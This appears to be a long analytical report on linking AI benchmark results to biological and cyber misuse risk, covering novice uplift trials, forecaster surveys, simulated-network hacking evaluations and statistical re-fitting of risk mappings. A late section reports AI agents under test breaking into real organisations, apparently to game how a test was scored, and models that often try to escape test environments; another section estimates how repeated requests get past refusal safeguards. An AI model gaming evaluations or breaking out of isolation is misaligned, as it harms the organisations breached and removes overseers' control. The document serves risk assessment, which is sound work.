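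Anyone who applied this mapping mechanically would have raised the annual risk to 1.5% that spring. Yet when the institute surveyed a new panel later in the year, the median was again 0.3%, even though the new definition was slightly broader, also covering outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second panel had a larger share of general forecasters, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because forecasters and experts had given similar answers in the first survey. Perhaps the first panel assumed that by the time a model was this good at virology, AI would be much more capable in other ways too. If so, reaching the score early implied a smaller increase in risk than the panel had forecast.

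The first survey also shows how much such a mapping depends on safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers.

### The Active Site trial

The non-profit Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 access to the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Righetti was one of the trial's two senior researchers.

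Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the judges did not know which group a sample came from. The AI models had no safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without this protection. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The researchers later relaxed the success criterion for virus production, but before they learned who had been in which group.

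Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected predictions before anyone knew the results. Their panel of 77, the Forecasting Research Institute's second, consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Success in all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
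|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the results are not enough to conclude that people who maintain a mapping should ask forecasters instead of virologists. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the order of the three groups held in more than three-quarters of the samples.

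### What four successes can rule out

The result is very hard to reconcile with the forecast of 27%. If each of the 77 people had a 27% chance of success, we would expect about 21 to succeed, and four or fewer successes would occur about once in a million trials. At the superforecasters' 16%, we would expect about twelve successes, and a result this low would occur about once in 280 trials. The 12% forecast for the internet group is easier to reconcile with the result. At that rate, we would expect nine successes, and five or fewer would occur about 9% of the time.

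The trial also doesn't rule out the panel's forecast of relative uplift. The median answers imply that models would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.25. The observed ratio was 0.79, but its 95% range runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with a model, but the whole trial had only nine successes, too few to show whether they were also wrong about how much a model multiplies a novice's chances.

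The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had much less chance of detecting an effect. They calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, rather than the odds.

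The trial is more informative about the difference between the groups in percentage points, which Righetti's mapping uses. The 95% range for this difference runs roughly from 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher, so his assumed gain of 10 points is just outside it. The highest ratios in the other range correspond to an internet group whose true success rate is well below 6.6%. The participants also had an easier job than making influenza. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, and the virus they made is generally considered simpler. A 10-point gain in making influenza, in the same eight weeks and with the same models, looks even less likely.

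The separate tasks provide more data, because more people succeeded at some of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |

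The clearest gain was in cell culture. The AI group succeeded more often, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and reached success about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a significant difference. However, this analysis leaves out people who dropped out, so it no longer compares two fully randomized groups.

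Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI models multiply a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The range also includes both a small reduction in success and a gain larger than the forecasters predicted.

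The 1.42 ratio does not apply to a whole workflow. If models multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, they would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. But the gains in the trial were uneven, and the AI group did slightly worse at cloning. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

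People with AI also got further through the tasks, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Those 21 leads are not independent evidence, because someone who fails an early step usually can't complete the later ones, so an early lead carries forward. Still, getting further would matter if participants had more time, because people who had reached a later step might eventually have finished.

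### How much the risk estimates moved

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small change in the forecasts is reasonable. The question covered accidental releases as well as attacks, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about accidents in professional laboratories. Forecasters who already thought novices were a minor part of the risk also had little reason to change their answer.

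Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what they would believe after a repeat of the trial with newer models. The answers give an explicit mapping from laboratory results to risk.

| Success rate with AI models in a future trial | Median annual outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the forecasters' answers, each extra percentage point of novice success adds about 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk. Righetti's mapping is more than twice as steep, adding 0.5 percentage points of risk for a 10-point gain, or 0.05 per point. The two are not strictly comparable, since his scenario involves a harder pathogen and a second worrying study. But an analyst can apply either one as soon as results from a new trial are out. For example, if 15% of novices succeeded with AI, a straight line between the forecasters' answers would put the annual risk at about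 0.5%.

The same line implies that a larger version of the 2025 trial would have improved the risk estimate only slightly. The true success rate with those models could plausibly have been as high as 13%, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.45% instead of 0.3%. In the first round of the survey, the middle half of the forecasters' risk estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Most of the uncertainty was therefore about what happens after a novice succeeds in the laboratory. The range was much narrower in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so they may have converged partly by copying each other.

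### Better answers on a computer

A study of novices working only on computers gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had a comparable expert score. Scale AI, where many of the researchers worked, notes that the gaps were largest on longer and more complex tasks.

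This range begins almost exactly where the range for a typical laboratory task ends. Accuracy on questions and success at a laboratory task are different measures, so comparing them directly proves little, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone. The computer study had its own weaknesses. Ten people without a science background did all the written questions, alternately with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, did the coding and longer design tasks, usually one each. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort.

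Results on the Virology Capabilities Test show that some of a model's benefit is lost when a novice uses it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts scored 22% on the test, novices with AI models 28%, and the latest models on their own 55–61%. Some of the difference between the last two figures comes from newer models, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models often did better alone than novices did with them. Basing a mapping on a model's own score means assuming that users can get the same performance out of the model and that a correct answer leads to a successful experiment.

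Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the laboratory results were worse. Experts write the test questions, in technical language that novices would not use, and a novice may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image to analyse, although images can help diagnose a failed experiment. However, neither sending images nor heavier use of the models predicted success in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure is more useful than reading about it.

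### Newer models and more skilled users

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models' advice contributed to participants' failures in the trial, which many people had attributed mainly to a lack of hands-on skill. With colleagues at SecureBio and the think tank RAND, they checked the participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. In the AI group, 60 people had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct. But many of them had asked for both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 tried a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

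The success rate was 41% among people with a workable plan, compared with 21% if all 56 had had one. If a better model had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the group would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan with a weak model may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

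Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A new trial might therefore find a larger uplift, but there appears to be no published randomised trial of novices using 2026 models in a laboratory. Newer models still make many planning errors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6% overall on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of complete experimental plans. On the part that requires a full protocol, it failed all ten attempts at 14 of 50 tasks. The original trial used a simplified version of cloning, so a repeat could show clear progress on that task while models remained unreliable at realistic ones.

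People disagree about how long a lack of laboratory experience will remain an obstacle. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists, 2026) argues that it is weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture results give this view some support, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at the task without AI, far more than the trial's researchers had expected from untrained people. The results on the other core tasks support the opposite view, because fewer than one in five people in either group completed them.

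More experienced users may gain more from AI than novices. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that people with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and are better at judging the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of AI on cell culture depended on prior biology experience, but their trial can't settle the question because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti calls for pilot studies of experts to start now, although expert teams are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when they work on something new.

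Righetti also proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test the models released in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as creating a leading biology benchmark, and adding another AI model to a trial costs little. Staff are harder to find than money, since the trial needed four people for more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running. He therefore limits his proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it still controls. A company can't do this with a model that anyone can download, even if a trial produces a worrying result six months later.

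Parry and colleagues' forecasters have already predicted the results of such repeats. Their median forecast is that 7% of participants with AI models would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. If the 2026 forecast is right, about five people in a group of 77 should succeed, and the chance of ten or more succeeding is only about 4%.

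## Checking a cyber mapping against simulated networks and real incidents

Analysts can gather far more evidence about hacking than about biology, because they can run an AI model many times against a practice network and criminals attack real companies every day. But each kind of evidence covers only part of the link between a benchmark score and harm.

| Evidence | What it can test | What it leaves out |
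|---|---|---|
| Isolated hacking puzzles | Whether a model has a particular skill | Whether it can combine skills in a long attack |
| Simulated networks | Whether a model can carry out an attack alone | Real users, defenders who respond and, often, the initial break-in |
| Trials of people with and without a model | Uplift | Newer models, and attackers unlike the volunteers |
| Incident records | The number and cost of known attacks | Failed and unreported attacks and, usually, how much AI helped |

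### A 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on both puzzles and simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that puzzles underestimate the risk, but its observation seems to imply the opposite, since a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its puzzle scores suggest.

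To test a whole attack, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

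With only ten attempts, the 95% range for the true success rate is wide, at 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before, so the improvement is probably real. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure there was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. Since both versions had the same name, a developer should record exactly which one produced each score.

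Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty, but this helps explain why completed attacks can double after only a modest improvement in ability.

The average number of steps is also a poor guide to how often a model finishes. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, averaged 17 steps, only one more than Opus 4.6, yet it finished once in ten attempts, according to a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A developer has to decide beforehand which measure its mapping will use. The completion rate matters more if the harm comes from a complete takeover, but the average may be a better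 indicator if attackers can already steal valuable data halfway through.

The Last Ones is easier than an attack on most real companies because the model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

### A harder network

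AISI next spent five months on Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11.

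Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence, but they don't show how much harder a network the model could have taken over. A mapping based only on completions of Zero Energy would rate Sol as harmless and Astra as almost certain to succeed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller gap between the two models. Average success on its end-to-end scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On tests with real software and hardware, success on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

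Zero Energy also had important limitations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards were off, the network had automated protection but no security team, and one Windows security feature did not work in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems earlier than AISI had intended, so the result is weak evidence about the initial break-in. AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

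AISI calls the result a floor, since a larger budget or human guidance might improve it. That floor applies only to this network, and a real company with a good security team might stop the models more often. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. SaferAI's nine models date from December 2025, so anyone using them should at least check the estimates again.

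### How fast cyber ability grows

AISI also estimates a time horizon for hacking, similar to METR's but with an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one, so a developer that had scheduled its checks using the November figure would soon have been checking too rarely.

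Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tests had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Without this limit, it could not calculate a horizon for the strongest models. The limit makes scores comparable, but the scores understate what an attacker using more tokens could do. On The Last Ones, models used up to 100 million tokens and were still improving.

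Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, using a version of the linking method behind its general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI also examined some sceptics' claim that the two models were about equally good, and found that several comparisons had used either an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The index includes AISI's puzzles and networks, so it isn't fully independent confirmation of AISI's results.

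Most of the benchmarks in the index measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness. The evidence that Mythos Preview is also much better at finding new ones is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic had given selected organisations access to the model. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined.

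Epoch AI seems right to conclude that the model's cyber ability is not just hype, although its advantage in finding flaws may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws are important. This matters for a mapping because cheaper searches and a more capable model can produce the same rise in recorded flaws.

### A trial overtaken within months

Puzzles and simulated networks don't measure how much AI helps a person carry out an attack. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI models from 2025. AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest of the three attacks, it raised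 the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical experience. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

Novices gained most on the early questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI helped mainly by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than by helping at every stage. Half of the people with AI encountered refusals, so this trial, unlike the Active Site biology trial, measured the combined effect of the AI's ability and its safeguards. A developer that uses the result should not subtract the effect of those safeguards again.

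In April 2026, some of the same researchers gave the challenges to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, running as agents that could carry out actions themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had up to eight hours. The instructions to the agents required no real hacking knowledge, and people intervened only when a process got stuck.

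This is strong evidence that the trial's low success rates no longer apply, but it isn't a new measurement of uplift. The researchers did not randomly assign novices to use the agents, and they infer that anyone able to install the software could get similar results. At least one agent built on progress left by another, which made its attempt faster and less expensive. A repeat trial should start every attempt from a clean copy of the test systems and include a group without AI. If novices with agents succeeded 90% of the time and those without AI succeeded 5% of the time, the mapping would need a much higher estimate of uplift. If most novices still failed to set up or direct the agents, the agents' success rate would be a poor estimate of the novices' success rate.

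### Why the same score can mean different harm

Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would leave the mapping incomplete, because similar abilities later appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models are now 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good as Opus 4.6, released that February, on puzzles and Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer estimate of 6 to 7 months, based on the later GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's cyber index. The two studies use different tests, so the newer figure does not show that the gap has widened.

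If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, they would match GPT-6 Astra's abilities between about January and April 2027. AISI warns that past delays may not predict how quickly open-weight developers will match the latest jumps in ability. The NCSC's deputy technology chief also expects the ability shown on Zero Energy to reach open-weight models during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

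Until then, safeguards on closed models can block some misuse. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are for single requests, and an attacker can make many. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting an answer, someone who made 20 requests would get at least one answer 83% of the time. Real requests aren't independent, and OpenAI can restrict accounts that look dangerous, so the share of attackers it stops could be higher or lower. Once an open-weight model has the same abilities, attackers can use it without these safeguards.

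Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and the NCSC now urges organisations to fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours instead of days. A small company without security staff may take much longer, so the same model could be more dangerous to a local dentist than to a bank.

The hypothetical developer can see the effect in its mapping. Without AI, criminal gangs succeed in 25% of attacks on small companies. With a model at C = 2, the mapping gives a success rate of 48%, assuming every gang has full access to the model.

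| Situation, with ability fixed at C = 2 | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| The model has safeguards, and one gang in five gets round them | 30% |
| An open-weight equivalent appears, and half of the gangs use it | 36% |
| All the gangs use it | 48% |
| All the gangs use it, but better defences halve everyone's odds of success | 31% |

The developer's limit is 40%, so the model's effect goes from acceptable to unacceptable and back while its score stays the same. These figures assume that each gang makes the same number of attacks. If easier attacks draw in more criminals, total harm could rise even in the last situation. The developer should therefore keep separate estimates for ability, access, attackers' use and defence, and date each one.

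### When the hardest step moves

SaferAI found another reason why one benchmark can lose its value, which is that the relative size of attackers' obstacles changes as AI improves. It calculated which steps contributed most to attackers' failures in its model of ransomware against small companies. Without AI, gaining more control over a computer was a bigger obstacle than spreading to other computers. With the best AI models of late 2025, spreading was the bigger obstacle. Getting into the company was the second-largest obstacle in both cases, but SaferAI expects it to become relatively less important with an AI model that solves every task on the two benchmarks SaferAI used.

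The calculation uses logarithms because the probabilities of success at each step multiply. If step i succeeds with probability pᵢ, its share of the total difficulty is

share = ln(1/pᵢ) / sum of ln(1/p) over all steps

Suppose that the invented attack has three steps.

| Step | Success without AI | Share of difficulty | Success at C = 2 | Share of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 70% | 26% | 75% | 39% |
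| Gaining control of a computer | 45% | 58% | 80% | 30% |
| Spreading through the network | 80% | 16% | 80% | 30% |
| Whole attack | 25% | | 48% | |

Without AI, a 15-point improvement in gaining control would multiply the success rate of the whole attack by 1.33. At C = 2, a further 15 points would multiply it by only 1.19. A benchmark of this skill could still distinguish models well while becoming less useful for estimating risk. The developer would learn more from a test of getting in, which is now the largest obstacle.

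AISI's simulated networks provide little evidence about whether AI helps attackers break into a network, because the models being tested start with access. Yet Murray and colleagues estimate that, across SaferAI's nine risk models, AI helps most with three of the fourteen attack stages: getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Better results on The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, therefore can't confirm the part of the mapping that covers getting in.

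SaferAI's result is also an expert forecast, and nobody has yet observed the shift in real attacks. SaferAI says it has not validated its models on incident data. The models keep defences fixed as AI improves, but companies would probably strengthen the step where attackers had started to succeed, which could make it the hardest step again. SaferAI's ranking is useful for choosing what to test next, but it is weak support for an exact cut-off score.

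### What incident records leave out

AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Such reports show that attackers use AI against important targets, but the mapping needs a success rate, which can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many similar attacks failed. Forty successful attacks could mean a 40% success rate over 100 attempts or a 4% rate over 1,000.

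Under-reporting can hide improvement among attackers. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to demand payment, but a victim of data theft may never notice it. If AI makes intruders better at avoiding detection, the number of known thefts could fall while the real number rises.

Deciding which attacks used AI adds another source of error. Suppose that AI assisted 30 of 100 known attacks. Investigators recognise half of these and wrongly blame AI for 10% of the other 70, so they record 15 + 7 = 22 AI-assisted attacks. The next year, they recognise 80% of the real cases and record 24 + 7 = 31, an increase of 41%, although attackers' behaviour has not changed. Sperisen and colleagues warn that attribution may get even harder if AI agents build on intrusions that someone else began.

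Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that would link misuse of AI models to actual attacks. An AI company can see requests that never led to a successful attack, while a security company sees the damage without knowing which model the attacker used. Matching their records would give at least a partial count of failed attempts. The count would miss most attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, and their share will probably grow.

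### Breaches by models under test

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened during tests, with no criminal involved. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, as described earlier. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to work out how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

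A misuse mapping counts only attacks by people, so it predicted zero harm from these events however capable the models were. Raising the developer's slope from 0.5 to 0.8 would not change that prediction, because the mapping leaves out this route to harm.

The breaches are also relevant to misuse, because they show that AI agents can get into real organisations as well as simulated ones. That is a reason to distrust a mapping based on the assumption that they almost never could. But the developer can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many other real targets the agents tried, and three or four breaches are no basis for re-fitting a curve about criminal gangs.

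The repair is a separate mapping for agents that cause harm without anyone intending it:

expected yearly harm = agent runs × probability that a run leads to a breach × damage per breach

One advantage of this route over crime statistics is that the developer can count all its runs, including those in which nothing happened. Suppose the invented developer makes 20,000 runs in a year and finds three separate breaches in its logs. The rate is 1.5 per 10,000 runs, with a 95% range from about 0.3 to 4.4. If it makes ten times as many runs the next year under the same conditions, it should expect about 30 breaches. If hundreds of agents join one attack, they should count as a single breach because their actions are not independent.

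The new mapping also has to lead to different safeguards. The developer needs stronger isolation and monitoring before it starts internal tests, because refusing criminals' requests would not have protected Hugging Face, and neither would restrictions that begin only when a model goes on sale. It would also be unsafe to wait until a model reaches a high level of misuse ability before applying these measures. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach did not involve Astra, the first model for which it could not rule out its "Critical" cyber level, so the models involved had presumably been rated lower.

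Breaches should remain rare if isolation works, so the developer would learn more by tracking models' attempts to leave the test environment. These may be frequent enough for the sequential tests it already uses for staged break-ins. Armadin's David Slater told Axios that his company's models often try to escape. The developer should record every attempt, whether or not it succeeds, along with the model version and the isolation measures in force. If attempts rise while breaches stay at zero, the isolation is probably working, but preventing harm now depends more heavily on it.

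## Re-fitting the mapping and moving the cut-off score

The hypothetical developer still has to correct its mapping for criminal attacks on small companies. With a model at C = 1.2, the mapping predicted 37.8 successes in 100 staged break-ins, but the attackers succeeded in 52. Several changes to the mapping would fit that result equally well but give very different cut-off scores.

### Five repairs, from mildest to most drastic

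| Repair | What changes | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | All predicted log-odds move by the same amount | Outcomes at one level of ability, and a reason to think that unaided attackers have changed too | It gives wrong answers at other levels if AI's effect has changed |
| Change intercept and slope | The amount that each unit of ability adds changes as well | Outcomes at two or more well-separated levels, one of which can be a group without AI | A few odd results at one end tilt the whole line |
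| Re-estimate every parameter | Each attack step, the number of attempts and the damage get new values | Many outcomes for each parameter | It fits chance variation |
| Ask the experts again | The judgements behind the curve change | A reason to doubt what the experts assumed, or new models beyond the range of the data | The experts share the same mistake or follow the latest headline |
| Rebuild with new routes to harm | The list of ways in which harm can happen grows | An incident or test result that no existing scenario can represent | The new part fits one incident and has almost no data behind it |

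*Learning from drops*, a review of prediction models in cancer research, recommends choosing among such repairs by the type and size of the error, the nature of the new information and the amount of data. If a model still ranks patients well, changing the intercept, or both the intercept and slope, may be enough. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical researchers, recommends measuring how well the old model does on the new data before changing it. Without this step, an AI developer can't later say how wrong its old cut-off was.

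The developer's mapping has only two parameters, so changing both re-fits it completely. SaferAI's cyber models have separate estimates for every attack step, for the number of attackers and for the damage, and re-estimating all of them would take far more data than anyone has.

### How the control group decides the repair

To choose between changing the intercept and changing the slope, the developer pays for another 100 attempts by people without AI, under the same conditions.

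Suppose that 37 of these succeed, compared with the 25 that the mapping predicts. Unaided attackers have improved by about as much as attackers with the model, so the developer leaves the slope alone and raises the intercept by 0.58, from −1.10 to −0.52. The cut-off becomes

C = (−0.405 + 0.52) / 0.5 = 0.23

Suppose instead that only 25 succeed. Unaided attackers are no better than before, so the model must be helping more than the experts thought. The intercept stays at −1.10, and the slope has to carry the mapping from there to the observed log-odds of 0.08 at C = 1.2:

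slope = (0.08 + 1.10) / 1.2 = 0.98

The cut-off is then 0.695 / 0.98 = 0.71.

| Mapping | Without AI | C = 1.2 | C = 2 | C = 3 | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 38% | 48% | 60% | 1.39 |
| Intercept raised to −0.52 | 37% | 52% | 62% | 73% | 0.23 |
| Slope raised to 0.98 | 25% | 52% | 70% | 86% | 0.71 |

Both repairs fit the 52 successes exactly. Shifting the intercept gives the lower cut-off, even though it implies that AI adds only 15 percentage points at C = 1.2, compared with 27 if the slope has changed. The cut-off is lower because the developer's limit applies to the attackers' total success rate, and once unaided attackers succeed 37% of the time, almost any help takes them past 40%.

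A limit on uplift would give a different cut-off. The original limit of 40% was 15 percentage points above the baseline of 25%. If the developer had written it as "no more than 15 points above whatever people can do without AI", the intercept shift would have put the cut-off at about 1.22. Either definition is defensible, but switching from one to the other after seeing the control group's results would change the policy rather than just re-fit the mapping.

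The result could also fall between the two. If 31 of the control group succeed, the best-fitting line has an intercept of −0.80 and a slope of 0.73, and the cut-off is 0.54.

### Choosing with a closed testing procedure

A more complicated repair always fits the existing data at least as well as a simpler one, so fit alone is a poor guide to which one to choose. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) proposes a rule that balances the evidence for a change against the danger of overfitting, or treating chance variation in the data as a real pattern.

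The rule compares each simpler option with the full re-fit. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, which extends it to outcomes with more than two categories, uses this order:

1. Compare the original model with the full re-fit. If the re-fit is not significantly better, keep the original and stop.
2. Compare an intercept shift with the full re-fit. If the re-fit is not significantly better, shift the intercept and stop.
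3. Compare a change in intercept and slope with the full re-fit. If the re-fit is not significantly better, change the intercept and slope. Otherwise, use the full re-fit.

Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test. The analyst calculates how probable the observed results are under each version, takes the logarithm of the ratio and doubles it. A large number favours the re-fit. The analyst changes nothing unless the first test rejects the original model. If that model is right, this keeps the chance of any unnecessary change at about 5%, whereas running several tests would normally increase it.

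The developer needs only the first two steps, because its full re-fit is the change in intercept and slope.

| Control group successes | Original against re-fit (must exceed 5.99) | Intercept shift against re-fit (must exceed 3.84) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 of 100 | 15.4 | 0.0 | Shift the intercept |
| 25 of 100 | 8.3 | 3.7 | Shift the intercept |

With 25 successes, the procedure narrowly selects the milder repair, even though the control group did exactly as well as the original mapping predicted. That repair shifts the intercept by 0.32, a compromise that fits neither group well. This happens because the sample is too small; with 150 attempts per group and the same success rates, the second statistic would have been 5.5 and the developer would have changed the slope.

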